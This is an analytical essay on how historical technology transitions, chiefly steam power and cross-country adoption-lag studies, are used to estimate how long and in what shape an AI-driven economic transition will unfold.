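# Using past technology transitions to estimate how long an AI transition will take and what shape it will have

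## What is being estimated, and how the inference from history works

Forecasters often estimate how long artificial intelligence will take to change the economy by looking at how long earlier technologies took. Steam power, electricity and computers each took decades to transform production, so forecasters usually conclude that AI will take decades too. One such estimate is 25 years. But people who accept this history draw opposite conclusions from it.

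Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, guessed in a 2024 essay for Roots of Progress that the AI transition will take decades, based on the history of engines and electric motors. Those took decades or centuries after the first practical invention to make the older technology obsolete. Crawford doubts that the AI transition will be fast, but finds sustained double-digit economic growth believable in the long run. In July 2026, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia on leave at the AI company Anthropic, drew a different conclusion from much the same cases. Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

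The remark appears in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the announcement of a public statement that Korinek organised with Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Tom Cunningham. Lichtenberg's *‘We are driving in the fog’* (2026) reprinted the statement, which makes three points: AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years; this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and over a vastly shorter time; and economists, policymakers and technology leaders must therefore start preparing now. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed at the outset, including 16 Nobel laureates, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the count near 2,000 within days.

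Those signatures don't show that the signers expect a fast transition. They include Daron Acemoglu, whom Lichtenberg describes as the field's most rigorous sceptic of claims about AI and productivity, and Tyler Cowen, the economist whose expectation of slow gains Crawford had cited in support of a transition lasting decades. The statement's wording is tentative enough to fit both men's views. As The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare…* pointed out, everything in it "may" or "could" happen. Its only number, ten years, concerns how powerful AI might become, and it gives no figure for how long the economy would then take to change.

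### What counts as a transition

A transition length is the time from a stated starting event to a stated end state, and it has no value until someone names both. For the end state there are at least four candidates in common use:

- most workers use the technology;
- most firms use it;
- national productivity, meaning output per hour worked, rises measurably because of it;
- the new way of working has replaced the old one.

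A technology's invention and its effects on different industries can be very far apart in time. Farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after the first practical steam engine, long after steam had changed mining and transport.

Estimates of even a single item on the list can differ widely. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) compares two surveys of AI use by firms. The US Census Bureau found about 17 percent of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 percent in November 2025. Most of the gap probably comes from who answered, since the Census sample represents American firms in general, few of which are large, and McKinsey's leans heavily towards big corporations. Someone who considers the transition complete once most firms use AI could conclude that it is over or that it has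 barely begun, depending on which survey they used.

Surveys of workers have the same problem. Gallup figures cited by Baily and colleagues show that half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, AI took about three years to reach half of workers if a single use counts, but it had not reached half by then if only daily use counts.

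Diffusion is the spread of a technology among people, firms or countries after it becomes available. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country. A country can have a short adoption lag but slow diffusion if a few firms buy machines early and the rest wait. Neither term covers the technology's effects on output or jobs.

Crawford's and Korinek's estimates differ partly because they measure to different end points. Crawford measures until the old technology is obsolete, the last of the four end states, while Korinek measures the time societies have to adapt, which presumably runs out a good deal earlier. This doesn't fully explain their disagreement, because Crawford also agreed in 2024 with Cowen's forecast of only modest gains over the following few years.

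### Capability is a separate clock

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI will be able to do something. Much of the argument about AI's economic future confuses it with a transition length. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives an example of the difference. One researcher predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, will arrive by 2030. An economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, in which case at least fifteen years pass between the capability and its large effects on work.

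Forecasters can also agree on a date but disagree about how we get there. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to transform the labour market in 2045, one because AGI arrives in 2030 and takes fifteen years to spread, the other because it arrives in 2040 and takes five. The history of steam and electricity is evidence about how long AGI would take to spread, but it has very little bearing on when AGI will arrive.

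Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then firms build it into widely used products and workflows. Finally, it begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets or national security. This scheme is useful, but it doesn't give a single starting date for AI as a whole, because AI capabilities arrive one after another. A tool for drafting emails and an agent that can run a software project enter the first stage in different years.

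### The inference in four steps

Nearly all arguments from past transitions have the same four steps, and each step can fail in a different way.

1. **Choose the cases.** The set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict a new one is the reference class. A forecaster who picks technologies famous for having been slow will find that transitions are slow.
2. **Date each one.** This requires a start and an end for every case. If one technology's clock starts at the laboratory and another's at the first useful product, the durations aren't comparable.
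3. **Summarise the durations.** The result may be an average, a median or a range. With only a handful of cases, one very slow technology can move an average by many years.
4. **Carry the result over to AI.** This assumes that whatever made the earlier transitions slow will also slow AI. If those causes are missing, or if AI faces new ones, the figure from history is the answer to a different question.

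Forecasters usually choose general-purpose technologies as their historical cases. People use these technologies across most of the economy, and the technologies keep improving and lead to further inventions. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with the light bulb, which raised output per hour while it was spreading. Once everyone had light bulbs, the boost to growth ended, leaving output permanently higher but growing no faster than before, whereas people kept finding new uses for electricity as a whole.

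An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, concludes that generative AI appears to have all three traits of a general purpose technology, and Baily and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. The classification seems reasonable, but people often infer too much from it, because none of the three traits concerns speed. A technology could take eight years or eighty to spread through the whole economy, improve constantly and set off a wave of inventions, and still meet the definition.

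*Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and two other OECD economists, applies the steps to project what share of firms will use AI in their core business by 2034. It uses electricity as the model for slow adoption, computers and the internet for medium, and mobile phones for fast. Each spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users adopted it. The paper keeps the three as separate scenarios instead of averaging them, and applies each to current rates of AI use. For the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany, it projects adoption in 2034 at 30 percent of firms on the slow path and about 60 percent on the fast one.

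They then multiplied adoption by the share of tasks that AI can speed up and by the average gain on such a task, which they set at 30 percent. The result was an extra 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for the United States and Britain. Much of this wide range comes from the choice of historical model, but the slow scenario also assumes less capable AI than the other two. All three scenarios rest on what language models could do in 2023, at best with extra software built around them. So the projection bases its speed of adoption on history but holds the technology nearly fixed, which is a strong assumption for AI.

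Reasoning from history can also produce forecasts that are much too fast. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams took the rate at which coal extraction doubled, generalised it in 1904 into a law of acceleration, and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams was extending a trend and had no reference class of finished transitions, but his reasoning was still weak at the fourth step, because a regularity in past data need not hold outside the conditions that produced it. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about history, such as what time frame and trajectory to assume, than on technical facts about AI. If they are right, expertise in building AI systems doesn't qualify anyone to settle the first step or the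 last.

### Estimates and bounds

Forecasters can draw three different claims from the same list of durations. A point estimate is a best guess that the transition will take about X years. A lower bound is a claim that it will take at least X years, and an upper bound is a claim that it will take at most X years.

Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose five past technologies took 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 years. The median is 30, and 30 is a fair point estimate for the next technology if it resembles the others. It is tempting to add that the next one will take at least 15 years, since nothing has ever been quicker. The data don't support that. If the new technology is simply one more case of the same kind, there are now six cases, each equally likely to be the fastest, and the chance that the new one beats the whole record is one in six. In general, with *n* past cases, it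 is

$$P(\text{new case is the fastest}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

For an argument that rests on steam, electricity and computers, *n* is three, so the chance that the newest transition will be the fastest is one in four. Reducing that chance to one in twenty would take nineteen comparable cases. The assumption that the newest transition is "one more case of the same kind" also makes the bound look safer than it is. Crawford concedes that the great transitions have sped up, with farming taking thousands of years to spread and industry taking centuries. If there is a trend towards shorter transitions, the newest case is more likely to be the fastest than the formula implies.

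The claim that "change cannot come faster than X" needs much stronger evidence than the claim that "change usually takes X". A single exception disproves the first claim but not the second, and a short list of past cases can't rule out an exception. A forecaster who wants a lower bound has to argue from causes, by identifying something that takes time and showing that money or effort can't shorten it and that the AI transition has to go through it. For example, if factories must be rebuilt before they gain anything, construction time sets a lower bound, but only for factories. An upper bound also needs a causal argument, in this case a reason why no obstacle could make the change take longer than X. Fast early adoption isn't such a reason, since the slow part may come later.

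Crawford offers a point estimate and labels it a guess, while Korinek claims that a transition of a few years is possible. These claims are compatible, since someone could hold that decades are most likely and that a few years has, say, a one-in-five chance. Crawford's essay doesn't supply the lower bound it would need to refute Korinek. Korinek would have to show that a short transition is probable, as well as possible, to refute Crawford.

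### Who uses the numbers

Which of these claims matters depends on the decision. Economic projections such as the OECD's need a central figure or a set of scenarios, because their users want to know roughly how much growth to expect by a given year.

For retraining, short transitions matter most, so a government has to ask how likely one is even if it believes a long one is more likely. Sarma and colleagues suggest that labour policy can respond to effects on jobs and wages as they appear, without relying on forecasts of capability. But measures such as retraining places, unemployment insurance funding, and benefits that workers can carry between jobs take years of legislative and administrative work to set up. If the transition is quicker than that work, help arrives after the people who needed it have lost their jobs.

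Pension planners look further ahead. A scheme that takes contributions from a thirty-year-old will be paying that person some forty years later, and its finances depend on wages and employment throughout that time. The length of an AI transition, ten years or forty, therefore matters a great deal, as does whether the change comes early or late within it.

Safety planning depends least on transition length. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is dangerous even before any firm adopts it, so Sarma and colleagues tie security measures to demonstrated capabilities. They also advise planning on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they consider being unprepared far more harmful than preparing too early. They acknowledge that premature rules can favour large incumbents and discourage research, and that the innovations lost as a result can't be counted. Their argument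 is about capability timelines, however, so even good evidence that the economy will take thirty years to absorb AI would not be a reason to put off testing a new model for dangerous abilities.

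## How start and end dates change the measured length: the steam engine

The steam engine is the oldest technology that forecasters compare with AI. Its history is documented well enough to compare different start and end dates, which give transition lengths from about 10 years to about 240.

The transition to steam power has four defensible start dates. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. James Watt patented a much better one in 1769. The first high-pressure steam engines and the first locomotives came in the early 1800s, but high pressure wasn't profitable in ordinary textile mills until the early 1840s.

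The end date is just as open to choice. If the transition ends with wide use in factories, a reasonable date is 1830, when steam first supplied as much power as water in Britain. It could also end when steam added most to British economic growth, between 1850 and 1870, or when working horses disappeared, in the 1950s in the United States. The table gives the approximate length in years for each combination of start and end dates.

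| Clock starts at | Steam matches water power in Britain (1830) | Steam's contribution to British growth peaks (1850–70) | Working horses nearly gone in the US (1950s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine (1712) | 118 | 138–158 | 240 |
| Watt's patent (1769) | 61 | 81–101 | 185 |
| First high-pressure engines and locomotives (about 1804) | 26 | 46–66 | 150 |
| High pressure pays in textile mills (early 1840s) | already past | 10–30 | 115 |

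The 240 years in the last column is the time machines took to replace animal muscle, which is what interests Crawford, but it is not really the length of the steam transition. The period starts in Britain and ends in America, and it covers the internal combustion engine as well as steam. Heavy machinery damages the soil, and steam engines never became light enough for most farm work. Farmers gave up their horses only after the internal combustion engine had made a practical tractor possible.

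### What had to improve

Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited pumping but not turning a grindstone or driving a sawmill. Crawford recounts in the Roots of Progress essay that, for a while, the best way to run a factory on steam was to pump water upstream and let it turn a water wheel. Watt and other inventors later got smooth rotary motion out of the engine.

The Newcomen engine burned so much coal that it made sense at coal mines and in few other places. It needed about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, while a Watt engine needed 12.5, according to figures collected by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004). High-pressure engines needed 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century, and very-high-pressure engines needed 2 by the early twentieth.

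This progress was uneven. A horsepower of steam in a Lancashire textile mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13 in 1850 and £8 in 1870. While the Lancashire cost was flat, engineers in Cornwall were improving high-pressure engines because coal was expensive for the tin mines there. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and mainly needed a dependable engine, so the Cornish design wasn't worth its extra cost to them until a better boiler arrived in the early 1840s. The decisive improvement, high-pressure steam, had therefore existed in working form for about forty years before it made economic sense for the country's leading industry.

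Size and weight were a separate problem. A Newcomen engine could fill a small shed, and even Watt's was too heavy to put on a vehicle. High-pressure steam let builders make an engine small and light enough to move itself along a track.

At sea, the weight of the fuel limited the use of steam. A ship made the first continuous steam crossing of the Atlantic in 1838, but steamships of that time burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, and the coal took up space that could have held cargo, especially on long voyages. Even in 1870, after large savings in fuel, steam was uneconomic on voyages of more than about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s, better engines and cheap steel hulls had made steam viable on voyages from Britain to the Far East.

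Coal was also a limitation, since workers had to haul it in bins and shovel it into a firebox. Refined oil, which burned more cleanly and could be pumped, arrived more than 150 years after Newcomen's engine.

### Why the number of horses rose

Horses remained useful for most of a century after railways arrived. The US agricultural census of 1860 reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" and said that railways tended to raise both their number and their value. According to the historian Ann Norton Greene, American track grew from 9,000 to 30,000 miles during the 1850s, while the number of horses and mules rose by 67 percent, to over 8 million.

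Part of that jump may come from a difference in what was counted. *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), a US Department of Agriculture compilation, includes about 1.2 million horses kept off farms in 1860 but has no such figure for 1850. Farm horses alone still rose by 44 percent in ten years, from 4.3 to 6.2 million.

Greene explains that trains and horses did different jobs. A locomotive could go only where there was track, and it was efficient only over long distances with few stops, because building up steam took time and fuel. Trains therefore took over long hauls, the work horses did worst. They brought far more freight and passengers to depots, and horses had to carry these onward. Rival companies increased the need for horses by keeping their lines apart. A traveller from Washington to New York in 1860 had to change depots in both Baltimore and Philadelphia and cross three rivers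 by ferry. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Horses*, Philadelphia at first banned steam engines from its centre for fear of fire and explosions, so horses pulled the railway cars into town.

Farm machinery had a similar effect. The reaper and other new machines replaced human labor, but horses pulled them. America had one horse for every five people in 1860 and one for every three in 1910.

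The number of horses and mules peaked at about 27 million around 1910, almost exactly two centuries after Newcomen's engine. City horses declined first, falling by half between 1910 and 1930. USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products* records that farms still had 11.6 million horses and mules in 1945, but fewer than 3 million in 1959. According to Greene, farmers didn't consider tractors reliable until the 1930s. Measured from then, tractors took about twenty-five years to replace farm horses.

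Early data can mislead forecasters about the direction of change. As late as 1900, someone who judged mechanisation by the number of working horses would have concluded that it was going backwards, because that number was still rising.

### When steam raised productivity

Crafts used a method called growth accounting, which splits the growth of output per worker into the parts that come from different sources. A technology can contribute in two ways. Workers may have more of the new equipment, or the equipment may itself become cheaper to run. For stationary steam engines, the kind that drove pumps and mills, the calculation amounts to

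$$\text{contribution per year} = s \times g + \frac{S}{T}$$

Here *s* is the share of national income earned by steam engines, *g* is the yearly growth of steam horsepower per worker, *S* is the saving from cheaper steam power as a share of GDP, and *T* is the number of years in the period.

From 1870 to 1910, income from stationary steam engines was 2.2 percent of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of about 0.09 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker. The annual cost of a horsepower also fell by £3.9 over the period, adjusted for inflation. For the 9.66 million horsepower in use, the saving was about £38 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, this adds about 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14.

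Crafts made comparable estimates for railways and steamships. These are the results, in percentage points added each year to the growth of British output per worker:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
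| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam raised output per worker by about 1 percent in total from 1760 to 1830, the period people usually call the Industrial Revolution. It added about 8 percent in the twenty years after 1850.

Railways account for most of the peak in steam's contribution. The contribution of stationary engines, the direct descendants of Newcomen's and Watt's, was still growing after 1870, when the total had already begun to fall. An end date set at the peak therefore depends on which uses of steam are counted.

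These estimates rely on engine data that are thin between 1800 and 1838 and again after 1870. Crafts also left out indirect benefits, such as the larger factories and denser industrial towns that better engines made possible. If he is right that these mattered more after 1850 than before, including them would strengthen the finding that steam's effect came late. The method also can't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, because investors would have put their money into something else.

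Crafts puts steam's peak impact about a hundred years after Watt's invention, but he uses a lag of about 80 years when comparing steam with electricity. The 80-year lag presumably ends around 1850, when steam's large contributions began, and the hundred-year lag around 1870. Electricity's lag was about 40 years, counted from the first commercial generating stations.

Transitions may be getting faster, but much of the apparent speed-up from 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity depends on the dates chosen. The electricity count starts with a product on sale, while the steam count starts with a patent on an engine that needed another 70 years of work before it suited most industries. Counting from the early 1840s instead would make steam the faster of the two, though that start is too late, since mills and mines had already been using Watt's engines profitably for decades.

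Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, compared steam, electricity and computing and found that all three had big effects on productivity, with a substantial delay for the first two. University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), which announced the study, reports that past gains took up to 40 years to arrive, a figure that often appears in discussions of AI. This fits electricity, whose big impact in America came about 40 years after Thomas Edison began distributing power in New York in 1882. But Crafts calls steam's effect on productivity negligible before 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent. The 40-year maximum therefore holds only if steam's start date is set well after the patent.

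Crafts doesn't expect AI to take as long as steam or electricity did, because rich countries now spend more on research, have better capital markets and have become quicker at exploiting new technology. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, draws the same conclusion from Crafts's work, because computing raised productivity sooner than steam had.

### Where to start the clock

Measuring a transition from the first mature product counts only the time adoption took, while measuring from the first invention also includes the years when the technology was not yet good enough for most uses. Both are legitimate, but they measure different things, and for steam they differ by more than a century.

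Whether steam power counts as mature depends on the use. Newcomen's engine was good enough for draining coal mines in 1712. Steam was good enough for most textile mills in the 1840s and for voyages to the Far East by the 1890s, but it never became good enough for most ploughing. This explains why almost half of Britain's steam power in 1870 was still in mining and cotton, while farming had hardly any. British farmers used so little because nobody sold a suitable machine, not because they were slow to adopt one.

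Starting the clock only once the product is good leaves out the slow part of the transition, so every transition will look quick. Deciding when a product became good also depends on hindsight. In 1790 Watt's engine would have seemed mature to nearly everyone, and engineers learned only later how much high pressure could add. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2019) treats high-pressure steam as one of the further innovations that a breakthrough needs before it can raise living standards. On that view, the decades spent developing it belong inside the transition, and removing them hides the main reason it took so long.

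Forecasters of AI's spread usually start from a usable product. They ask how long the economy will take to change once AI can do a given job, and they use a separate capability timeline to estimate when AI will be able to do it. A forecaster who does this and then uses steam's 80 or 150 years counts the years of improvement twice, once while waiting for AI to become good enough and again in the historical figure. The comparable figure for steam is the time a particular industry took to convert once there was an engine that suited it.

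I think the reply is right about the arithmetic, but it works only where the product really is good enough.

Crawford's estimate of decades for AI starts from an earlier point, when developers are still fixing the product. In October 2024 he judged AI ready for some uses, such as coding assistance and image generation, but not for those where reliability is critical, and he listed weak memory, planning and fact-checking among the problems still to fix. These are faults in the product, like the Newcomen engine's heavy use of coal, and developers have since reduced several of them. For any job where such faults remain, a measure of adoption time alone would not yet have started.

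## What adoption data for many technologies show

Steam is only one technology, and a historian can choose which dates to use for it. Economists have also used a single method to date the adoption of dozens of technologies in more than a hundred countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. That average measures how late technologies arrived around the world, not how long they took to change a leading economy.

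The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied technologies ranging from steamships and the telegraph to MRI scanners and the internet. They used national totals, such as the number of cars in use or the kilowatt-hours of electricity generated.

### Separating arrival from intensity of use

A country with few telephones may have got them late, or it may have had them for decades without many people buying one. Comin and Hobijn distinguished these cases by looking at how growth changed over time instead of at the total. Use of a new technology grows fastest, in percentage terms, just after it arrives, and then growth tapers off. A country where growth is still slowing sharply probably started recently, however many telephones it has.

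In a handbook chapter, Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, reduce the idea to a curve of this form:

$$y(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\ln(t - T)$$

*y* is the logarithm of the amount in use and *T* is the year the technology arrived. The adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention. A higher *a* represents more intensive use and lifts the whole curve. A later *T* moves the curve to the right. The constant *b* sets a steady trend. The last term grows by *c*/(*t* − *T*) a year, so it adds ten times as much growth five years after arrival as fifty years after.

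Comin and Hobijn's full model also allows for national income, since richer countries buy more of everything. They estimated the trend and the curvature from American records, which they considered the most reliable, and applied them to all other countries, so only *a* and *T* could differ between countries. For steam and motor ships, the method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japan started later than Argentina but used these ships more intensively.

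*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) gives an example of adoption lags and gaps in intensity of use moving in opposite directions. Steam and motor ships reached Indonesia 131 years later than Britain, and personal computers reached Vietnam 11 years later than the United States, but the gap in intensity of use was larger for computers.

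### How long technologies took to arrive

The working-paper version, Comin and Hobijn (2008), has the detailed estimates, with an average lag of 47 years instead of 45. The median was 35 years, lower than the average because some lags were very long, and the standard deviation was 39 years. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation and differences between countries for 18 percent, so a forecaster's choice of past technologies matters more than the choice of country.

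The table gives lags in years for eight of the technologies. The American and British figures come from adding each country's reported deviation to the average.

| Technology | Counted from | Average country | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 | 42 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 57 | 106 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 54 | 2 | 20 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 | 14 |
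| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 | 15 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The railway row can't be right. It implies that passenger railways arrived in Britain in 1931, although the 1825 starting date is that of an English railway, and in the United States in 1882, more than twenty years after the country had 30,000 miles of track. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that their model often fits passenger railways and telegraphs badly. Both later declined in the United States, which distorted the American trend that Comin and Hobijn applied to all other countries.

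The averages already exclude the worst estimates. Of 1,278 combinations of a technology and a country, nearly a third were dropped because the estimated arrival date was more than ten years before the invention, and a few more because the estimate was too imprecise. That left 836. I trust any single entry much less than the broad pattern, in which lags run from about a century for early transport to about a decade for digital technology.

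### Larger samples and newer technologies

Two later studies extended the work and found similar averages. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) covered 25 technologies in 139 countries, adding cases such as cotton spindles, tractors, fertiliser and organ transplants, and found an average lag of 42 years. They also found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they got new technologies while falling further behind in how much they used them.

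The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, published the most recent extension, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, in 2026. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo added mobile networks and clean energy, bringing the total to 31 technologies, and found an average lag of 41 years. The lags for digital technologies are shorter: 14 years for personal computers, 6 for the internet, 8 for second-generation (2G) mobile networks, 7 for 3G and 2 for 4G.

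Part of the drop to two years comes from the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues count 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, when engineers had already finished most of the work. They count solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, and solar power's average lag is 56 years. The end points differ too. They measure mobile networks by how many people live within reach of a signal, whether or not those people own a phone that can use it.

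Electric cars have an average lag of 37 years, counted from a General Motors prototype in 1973. Nearly all of the 21 countries in that sample have lags between 33 and 40 years. Such different countries most likely started at almost the same time because they were all waiting for the same product to become good enough. As with steam, much of the apparent delay in adoption was time spent developing the technology.

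### Why 45 years is not a transition length

Using the 45 years as the time a technology needs to transform an economy involves several errors, some of which make the estimate too high and others too low.

The average covers all the countries with usable data, many of them poor. The 15 lags for the United States average about 21 years, less than half the average for the whole sample. Most forecasts of AI's economic effects are about rich countries, so the U.S. average is more relevant.

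The count also usually begins at invention, which makes the lag too long for forecasting what happens once AI can do a job. The problem varies by technology, and it is smaller for electricity because that count begins in 1882 with a working commercial power station.

However, the lag ends when a technology arrives, so it leaves out any further delay before the economy changes, which may be long. The estimates put electricity's arrival in the United States at about 1902, but Crafts dates its big effect on productivity there to around 1922, roughly 40 years after 1882, so about half of that delay came after arrival.

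Because of these opposing errors, 45 years is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the length of a transition. If applied to AI, the figure would be a forecast of when the average country starts using the technology. That forecast has already failed, since Fink and colleagues report that about three quarters of generative AI traffic came from outside the United States within a month of launch.

### The logistic curve and the 10–90 duration

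To measure how long a technology takes to spread after it arrives, researchers usually track the share of potential users who have adopted it and fit a logistic curve:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t-m)}}$$

Here *s*(*t*) is use in year *t* as a fraction of its final level, *m* is the year use reaches half that level, and *k* sets how steep the curve is, which has the shape of a symmetrical S.

The 10–90 duration is the time a technology takes to go from 10 percent to 90 percent of its final level of use. To calculate it, rearrange the equation to give the year in which use reaches any level *s*:

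$$\frac{s}{1-s} = e^{k(t-m)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = m + \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

At 10 percent, the ratio *s*/(1 − *s*) is 1/9. At 90 percent it is 9. Subtracting the earlier year from the later one gives

$$t_{90} - t_{10} = \frac{\ln 9 - \ln(1/9)}{k} = \frac{\ln 81}{k} \approx \frac{4.39}{k}$$

With *k* = 0.2 the duration is 22 years, and with *k* = 0.4 it is 11. The duration doesn't depend on the midpoint *m*, so a technology can arrive very late and still spread quickly. Evidence that technologies now arrive sooner therefore isn't evidence that they spread faster afterwards.

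The 10–90 duration leaves out the slow beginning of adoption. Going from 1 percent to 10 percent takes ln(11)/*k*, or 12 years when *k* is 0.2. At that rate the 10–90 duration is 22 years, so the technology has hardly any users for more than a decade before those 22 years start.

The 10–90 duration also depends on the final level of adoption, which nobody knows in advance. If 60 percent of firms will eventually use a technology, the duration is the time adoption takes to rise from 6 percent of firms to 54 percent. Early data are a poor guide to the final level because the first part of the curve looks much the same whether adoption will stop at 30 percent or at 90.

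Logistic curves, which are S-shaped, fit well when the measure is the share of people or firms that have adopted a technology. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted them to the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers in 1957, and Comin and Mestieri's handbook chapter lists later successes with other technologies, including factory machinery and a new antibiotic. The S shape has two common explanations. People may learn about a technology from those who already use it, so it spreads slowly until there are enough users to learn from. Or firms may differ in how much they would gain, so those with the most to gain buy first and most of the others follow as the price falls.

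The curve fits much worse when the data measure how much a technology is used. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, tried to fit it to about 5,700 combinations of a technology and a country, using measures such as cars per person or card payments per person. They judged the fit poor in 3,507 of them, or 62 percent. In some cases the fitted curve began before the technology was invented. In others, use per person fell even though no better technology had appeared, as with cars in Tanzania, where the population grew faster than the number of cars.

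The most common failure among the curves Comin and colleagues could fit was that use had no fixed ceiling. Once a household has electricity, the amount it uses can keep rising for generations as people buy more appliances. They found 1,171 additional failures of this kind, though they decided which technologies lacked a ceiling partly by judgement. Another large group failed because the data had too little curvature to fit, which may only mean that the records began late. A stricter count in the handbook chapter leaves out those cases and technologies that had become obsolete, and the logistic curve still failed in 53 percent of the remaining 3,921 cases.

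A forecaster can therefore give a 10–90 duration for the share of firms that use AI, which is what the OECD economists projected with their S-shaped curves. There may be no such duration for the amount of work that firms hand over to AI, because that amount may have no final level. A close fit to past data doesn't show that a final level exists, because nearly any rising curve will closely match a rising series. Where Comin and colleagues could fit a logistic curve, it accounted for over 90 percent of the variation in 92 percent of cases, including many that they later rejected.

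### How far lags can keep shrinking

Comin and Hobijn found in a working paper that when a technology was invented ten years later than another, the lag between its invention and its adoption by a country was 4.3 years shorter on average. This lag shrank at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before computers.

A straight line with that slope soon gives impossible answers. Starting from the average of 47 years, the lag reaches zero after

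$$\frac{47}{0.43} \approx 109 \text{ years}$$

The invention dates of the 15 technologies average about 1897, and a fitted line passes through the point given by that average and the average lag. If extended, the line would reach a lag of zero for a technology invented around 2006. For ChatGPT, released in 2022, it would give a lag of about minus seven years, which is impossible. Comin and Hobijn say the trend "cannot go on forever", though they add that it had lasted for 200 years.

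A proportional decline avoids this problem, because a lag that shrinks by a fixed percentage never reaches zero. Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimate that lags fall by about 1.06 percent for each year later that a technology was invented, which halves them every 65 years. The table compares the two patterns, though they come from different samples of technologies.

| Year of invention | Lag on a straight line (years) | Lag with proportional decline (years) |
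|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 80 | 69 |
| 1885 | 52 | 35 |
| 1950 | 24 | 17 |
| 1983 | 10 | 12 |
| 2009 | −1 | 9 |
| 2022 | −7 | 8 |

The two columns are closest for technologies invented in the late twentieth century. After that, the straight line falls below zero, while the proportional decline flattens out. The proportional version makes more sense to extend, but it still only describes the past. For Western countries alone, the decline was 0.76 percent a year, which halves lags every 91 years. Rich countries already adopted early, so their lags had less room to shrink.

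Individual technologies also differ widely from the trend. Fink and colleagues date both the solar cell and the kidney transplant to 1954, yet the average lag is 56 years for the solar cell and 14 for the kidney transplant. They date both the personal computer and the electric car to 1973, with lags of 14 years for the computer and 37 for the car. In Comin and Mestieri's regression, the year of invention accounts for only 40 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the lag. The fact that AI is new is therefore a weak basis for predicting how fast it will arrive in any given place.

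Fink and colleagues found a much steeper decline, 5.7 percent a year, among technologies invented after 1990. But that group consists of 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of the same technology, and operators could put each new generation on masts they had built for the previous one. The 2G estimates also rest on usable results from only 23 of 110 countries.

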